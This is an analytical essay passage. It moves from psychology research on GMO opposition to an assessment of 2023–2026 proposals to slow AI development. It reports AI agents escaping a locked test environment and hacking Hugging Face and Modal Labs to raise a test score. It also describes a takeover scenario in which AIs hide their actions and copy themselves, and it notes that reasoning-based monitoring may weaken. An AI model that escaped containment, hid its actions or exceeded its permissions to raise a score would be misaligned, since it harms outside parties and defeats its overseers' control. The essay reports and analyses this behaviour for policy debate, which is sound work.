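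In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) deny that the survey found anyone who ignores consequences. They ask whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because it harms children. People who think modified food causes cancer may find it just as hard to imagine a version with great benefits and minor risks. In the survey, absolutists who saw more risk in the food wanted stricter regulation, and this link was stronger than among other participants.

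The original researchers replied that absolutists can see plenty of harm, and are absolutists because they refuse to trade it against anything else. They also suspected that some people see risks because they already dislike the food. Gray and Schein calculated that perceived risk explained 24 times as much of the variation in support for regulation as disgust did. The original researchers answered that this calculation credited risk with nearly everything that risk and disgust explained together. They put the ratio at between about four and five, so perceived risk still explained more than disgust.

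*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* likewise defends the view that people oppose the food because they think it is unsafe and doubt its value. Another critique, *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* (dhicks, 2016), questions how much the survey items can show. People may also read "minor risks" as a company's claim and answer accordingly. Taken at their word, many opponents in the survey would fail the test about evidence. But the survey can't show what they would do if they came to believe the evidence, and Scott et al. accept that people often break values they call absolute.

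Later work by the same group supports both sides to some extent. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States*, a survey by Inbar, Scott and Rozin that also covered France and Germany, found that 93% of French opponents and 87% of German ones said consequences wouldn't matter. But in a 2019 talk, the same researchers reported that between 9% and 31% of absolutists changed their minds, depending on the kind of argument. According to the talk's title, the opposition responds specifically to moral counterarguments, so people who ignore facts about safety may still listen to other reasons.

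### Knowledge and confidence

Paul Rozin, one of those three psychologists, also helped compare what people knew with what they thought they knew. Penn, his university, summarised the result as showing that the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food think they know the most about it but know the least. In the first survey, 501 American adults rated their opposition from 1 to 7 and answered 15 true-or-false science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. On average, people who were one point more opposed scored 1.35 points lower on knowledge and rated their own understanding higher.

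That adds up to a difference of about eight points between the mildest and strongest opponents, on a scale from −45 to 45, so many strong opponents must have known more than many supporters. When the researchers surveyed people in the United States, France and Germany, confidence rose with opposition in all three countries, but knowledge clearly fell only in the United States. An older survey had found lower knowledge among strong opponents in 20 of 25 European countries. Questions about electrons also don't test what people know about a crop's effects on wildlife or who will profit from it.

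Other surveys only partly support the idea of the confident, ignorant opponent. In the South Korean study *The influence of consumers' knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, Hwang and Nam (2020) found that people who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk in modified food but also tended to be better educated. In *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle*, the most confident participants were more likely than the others to be extremely negative (about 21%, compared with 10–14%), but most of them were not.

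The findings don't automatically apply to other technologies. The same researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy but no clear one for climate change, where people's politics seemed to matter more. Disgust may play a smaller part in opposition to artificial intelligence than in opposition to something people eat. Anyone who claims that critics of AI are ignorant and overconfident would have to survey them. Even if the average critic were both, that wouldn't answer the arguments of the best-informed critics.

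### Support that ignores consequences

Supporters of a technology can be just as insensitive to evidence. Scott et al. couldn't have found such people, because they asked whether modification should be banned however great its benefits, but not whether it should be allowed however great its risks. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, based on a survey of British adults, reports that people strongly in favour of genetics were also unusually sure that they understood it. On average, their confidence was justified. But a supporter who understands how scientists insert a gene may still be wrong about what will happen when farmers plant the crop.

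Supporters can also avoid criticism by choosing whom to listen to. MIT Technology Review described a panel that President Clinton's advisers assembled in the 1990s to consider putting computers in American schools. Nearly all its members were known enthusiasts, and prominent sceptics such as Neil Postman and Larry Cuban were not invited. The panel's reports stressed that its members were unanimous, but enthusiasts were likely to agree, so their unanimity was not evidence that computers would help children learn.

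The six tests apply to these supporters with small changes. They should be able to explain how the benefit will come about, say what harm haste might do, and name a result that would make them stop. A supporter of nuclear power who says that no accident could ever change her mind fails the test about evidence, even though the death rates support her position.

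## Calls to slow artificial intelligence, judged by these tests

Many of the people who want to slow artificial intelligence are also building it, so calling them opponents of the technology would be odd. Since 2023 they have made public appeals for very different things, and none of these appeals easily passes all six tests.

### What each call asks for

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training anything more powerful "for at least 6 months". The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but no major laboratory paused.

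The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". It set no date for lifting the prohibition.

The signers of the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which came out on 28 July 2026, asked for much less. All 1,224 were employees of leading AI companies, and they wanted the American government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The frontier means the most capable models that exist. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200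 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

One signer was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 12 September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that we must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and those countries' governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not want anyone to stop training models.

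On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law to slow it and announced two measures at Anthropic. The company has moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to similarly require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

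OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

### How AI might escape control

The July signers fear that AI will soon do much of the research that improves AI. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and every generation requires the same amount of work. If the first takes 12 months, the next will take 6 and the one after 3, so any number of generations could arrive within two years. But if each generation instead requires twice as much work as the last, a new one will arrive every 12 months.

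Anthropic's recent progress is closer to the first case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI helps with the work. This is good evidence that progress has sped up, but it covers only one company and can't show how long this will last.

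The July signers don't explain how faster research, which doesn't kill anyone by itself, could lead to deaths. They warn that AI might develop "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but don't mention extinction. According to thezvi, the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The 2025 statement mentions extinction, but only as one of several concerns.

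Nate Soares criticised the July letter as too mild and supplied the steps it left out. In his account, future AIs learn to hide what they are doing, copy themselves, make themselves smarter and develop their own technology. Eventually their automated factories and data centres cover the continents and leave no room for people. This explains how the harm would reach everyone, as the first test requires, but most of the steps are predictions that nobody has been able to check.

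### What the Hugging Face incident shows

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was an incident in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a locked test environment. To score higher on a test of their hacking skills, they broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it took about a week to discover that its agents were probably responsible.

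The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can do harm without being asked to. It also shows that hundreds of them can cooperate on something their makers never wanted, and that the makers may not notice at once. But the agents were trying to get a better score, and there is no sign that they were trying to hurt anyone. Amodei himself says that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The incident therefore supports one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, which is that AI may pursue aims its makers don't share, but it is very little evidence about whether people could stop a more capable system.

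Amodei worries about a group of agents that behaves just as badly but is more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, a disaster that humanity would survive.

Someone who shares Wildavsky's outlook could find the incident reassuring. The error was small, people survived it, and the companies became more careful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to let in outside evaluators. This is a fair reading of one incident, but it is less comforting if a later system could hide its failures or do damage that nobody could repair.

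Another explanation is that OpenAI was careless about security. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks his argument holds whether the year's hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from negligence across the industry. The cause does affect the remedy, because careless companies may need better security more than a slower pace. But both explanations could be true, since these agents would still have been trying to get out even if better security had contained them.

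### What a slowdown would stop

Critics complain that nobody has defined a slowdown, and they are largely right. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's first essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents.

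The proposals and measures differ in what they would stop and in what would let the work resume.

| Proposal or measure | What it stops | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No definite condition |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | No set period | Scientific consensus and public support |
| July 2026 letter | Nothing yet | – | – |
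| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | The date |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, at every leading company | 60 to 90 days at first | The date, unless an agency extends it |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluating its most capable models | No set period | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards |
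| OpenAI's proposed limits | Progress beyond each threshold | No set period | Evidence of adequate safeguards |
| AI Futures Project's plan | AI research at first, then a slowdown under a treaty | Many years | High confidence that people can build superintelligence safely |

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research. It would then postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the former by about two months and the latter by about three and a half to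 five months.

These estimates come from a very uncertain model, and its makers want a much longer slowdown. But if the danger comes from AI speeding up AI research, a rule that keeps new models out of that research addresses it directly, while delaying one training run does little to slow that research. Even a short delay could still make the AI model safer, because Anthropic says it will use the time to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal.

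OpenAI wants to set its thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicted text better would have a lower figure. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A company can also train a model to be much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a dangerous model may not have a lower perplexity.

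OpenAI would therefore use other evaluations as well, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. This could be a real restriction. Researchers currently monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned this may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

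The companies' own pauses do worst on the test about end conditions. Anthropic will begin training when it is satisfied with its progress, and OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident in its safeguards. Outsiders can't observe either condition. Amodei's proposed law does better because it sets a period and lets an agency extend it. But as Business Standard points out, there is still no agreed way to decide whether a model is safe to use in training its successor.

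### Costs, changes of mind and equal standards

The people calling for a slowdown have said little about the harm it would do. Amodei comes closest to addressing it. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he doesn't estimate how many patients would die if those cures came a year or two later.

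If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a two-year delay would result in about 62 million more deaths. If we count only people now alive, the delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 5% would need to believe that two years of work could remove about a sixth of it, which is plausible. Anyone who puts it at 0.5% should reject the delay, because even eliminating the risk would not meet the threshold.

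Anthropic's six-week delay is much easier to justify. If it postpones everything by three days, it would lead to at most about half a million deaths, even if AI would prevent every death. Reducing the risk of extinction by less than 0.01 percentage points would make up for that.

Amodei has changed his mind as the evidence changed. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers had only weak models to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He is probably right about the experiments, but governments could have spent those years preparing inspections and agreements, which the July signers say the world still lacks. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* already suggested an international inspectorate and a yearly limit on the growth of AI capabilities.

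Since 2023, companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. The 2023 signers should have learned from this too, and anyone who wants the same limit today is ignoring the evidence.

Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't. Amodei's forecast about the botnet is easier to check. If AI systems are still far from that capability in September 2027, he should conclude that the danger is growing more slowly than he feared.

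The 2025 statement is the most consistent in applying equal standards. The biologists who fear mirror bacteria want nobody to make them until there is strong evidence that they would be safe, and the statement's signers want much the same for superintelligence. Altman came close to agreeing in September. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he told the United Nations Security Council that developers shouldn't train AI systems without a strong case that people would stay in control.

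Amodei reverses the burden of proof, since Anthropic will carry on unless it becomes convinced that AI can't be safe. Soares says experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if they disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. Amodei could answer that superintelligence offers far more than a bridge or a mirror cell, and that others will build it if Anthropic stops. Those are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but they concern how much caution would sacrifice and whether it would work, not how safe superintelligence is.

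### China and the president

The most serious objection to slowing down is that China might not slow down too. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, the extra year or two he wants is at least as long as that lead, and American companies that slowed down alone would probably fall behind. The world would then get the same technology from a government Amodei trusts less, perhaps with fewer safeguards. He hopes to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and to coordinate with China on safety.

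Lifland and his colleagues agree that the lead is short but conclude that the United States can't gain enough time without an international agreement, because they think it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing the race.

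This plan's weakness is that America would use up part of its lead before knowing whether China would agree. But a pause that gave up some of that lead could give China the kind of confidence that sometimes persuades a player in Grace's game to hold back. A six-week pause at one company is probably too short to convince anyone. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

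Alberto reports that President Trump dismissed Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This is an objection to slowing down and does not address whether AI might kill everyone. It also assumes that the winner would control the AI it built. Winning may well be worth the risk if that control is nearly certain, but if there is a substantial chance that nobody would be in control, finishing first could be a disaster for the winner too.

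Trump hasn't rejected every precaution. Amodei notes that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its accord with AI companies supports something like his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that decides to race isn't bound by it.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is partly true, since Amodei wants to keep the export controls and says that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". If an agreement on those terms required China to stay in second place, China would have little reason to sign it. But this is an objection to the terms, and an agreement that slowed both countries equally could resolve it without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

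### Who gains from the warning

Other critics object to Amodei himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, least of all under the head of the company he thinks is winning. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day.

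The rise doesn't show that investors liked the essay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. It more convincingly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training or can check when the work is ready. It adds that the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. If so, the delay is probably real, since lying in a prospectus is risky, but it was less of a new sacrifice than it appeared.

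Readers don't have to trust Amodei on his two main reasons for slowing down, because METR has examined the evidence that research is speeding up and has investigated the Hugging Face attack. But they have to take his word for when Anthropic originally planned to start training.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. The accusation gained some support in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied, according to UA.News, that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI in public and most of them distrust the industry. His point is reasonable, but the leak shows that some of the drafting happened in private.

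Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that only the largest companies can afford enough lawyers to influence the rules, and that Amodei does not consider how to control the officials who could shut a model down. These objections concern the remedy, so they would have force even if the danger were certain. Amodei does ask for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The proposed waiting period might also hurt the leading company most, since it could not use its best model while rivals caught up. But if everyone slows by the same amount, the current leaders will stay ahead, and Amodei presents protecting their commercial advantage as one of the benefits.

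The July signers are harder to accuse of serving one company, but they may not represent their colleagues. By one count, which thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's and DeepMind's. People who didn't sign may still have agreed with the letter, and some may never have been asked or may have been afraid to sign. The letter shows that many insiders are worried, but not that most are.

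### Jobs, art and data centres

People also want to slow AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. The 2023 signers asked whether companies should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones. The 2025 statement lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom alongside extinction. Its signers include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and several actors and musicians. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025.

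Some opponents of the July letter have tried to discredit it by linking it with the movement against data centres. The link doesn't weaken the letter's argument, because whether AI could escape human control doesn't depend on its effect on electricity bills. An illustrator may have an excellent case against companies that train AI on her pictures without paying her, but no opinion about whether AI could cause extinction. If she signs a letter that mentions both, her signature isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone.

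Support from people with different concerns can make the remedy less precise, though. A ban on new data centres might please both people who dislike the noise and people who fear superintelligence, but AI companies could keep training models in their existing ones. Someone concerned only about extinction would do better to support limits on the largest training runs, or on the use of AI in AI research.

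It can also make a pause harder to end. The illustrator would have no reason to support lifting a ban because scientists had shown that superintelligence was safe, and the 2025 statement's demand for strong public support would let people like her keep the ban in place. Her complaint might deserve that much influence, but then the ban would no longer be only about safety. A government that pauses AI to prevent extinction should therefore make the end of the pause depend on that danger, and deal with artists' pay, lost jobs and electricity bills in separate laws that can outlast the pause.
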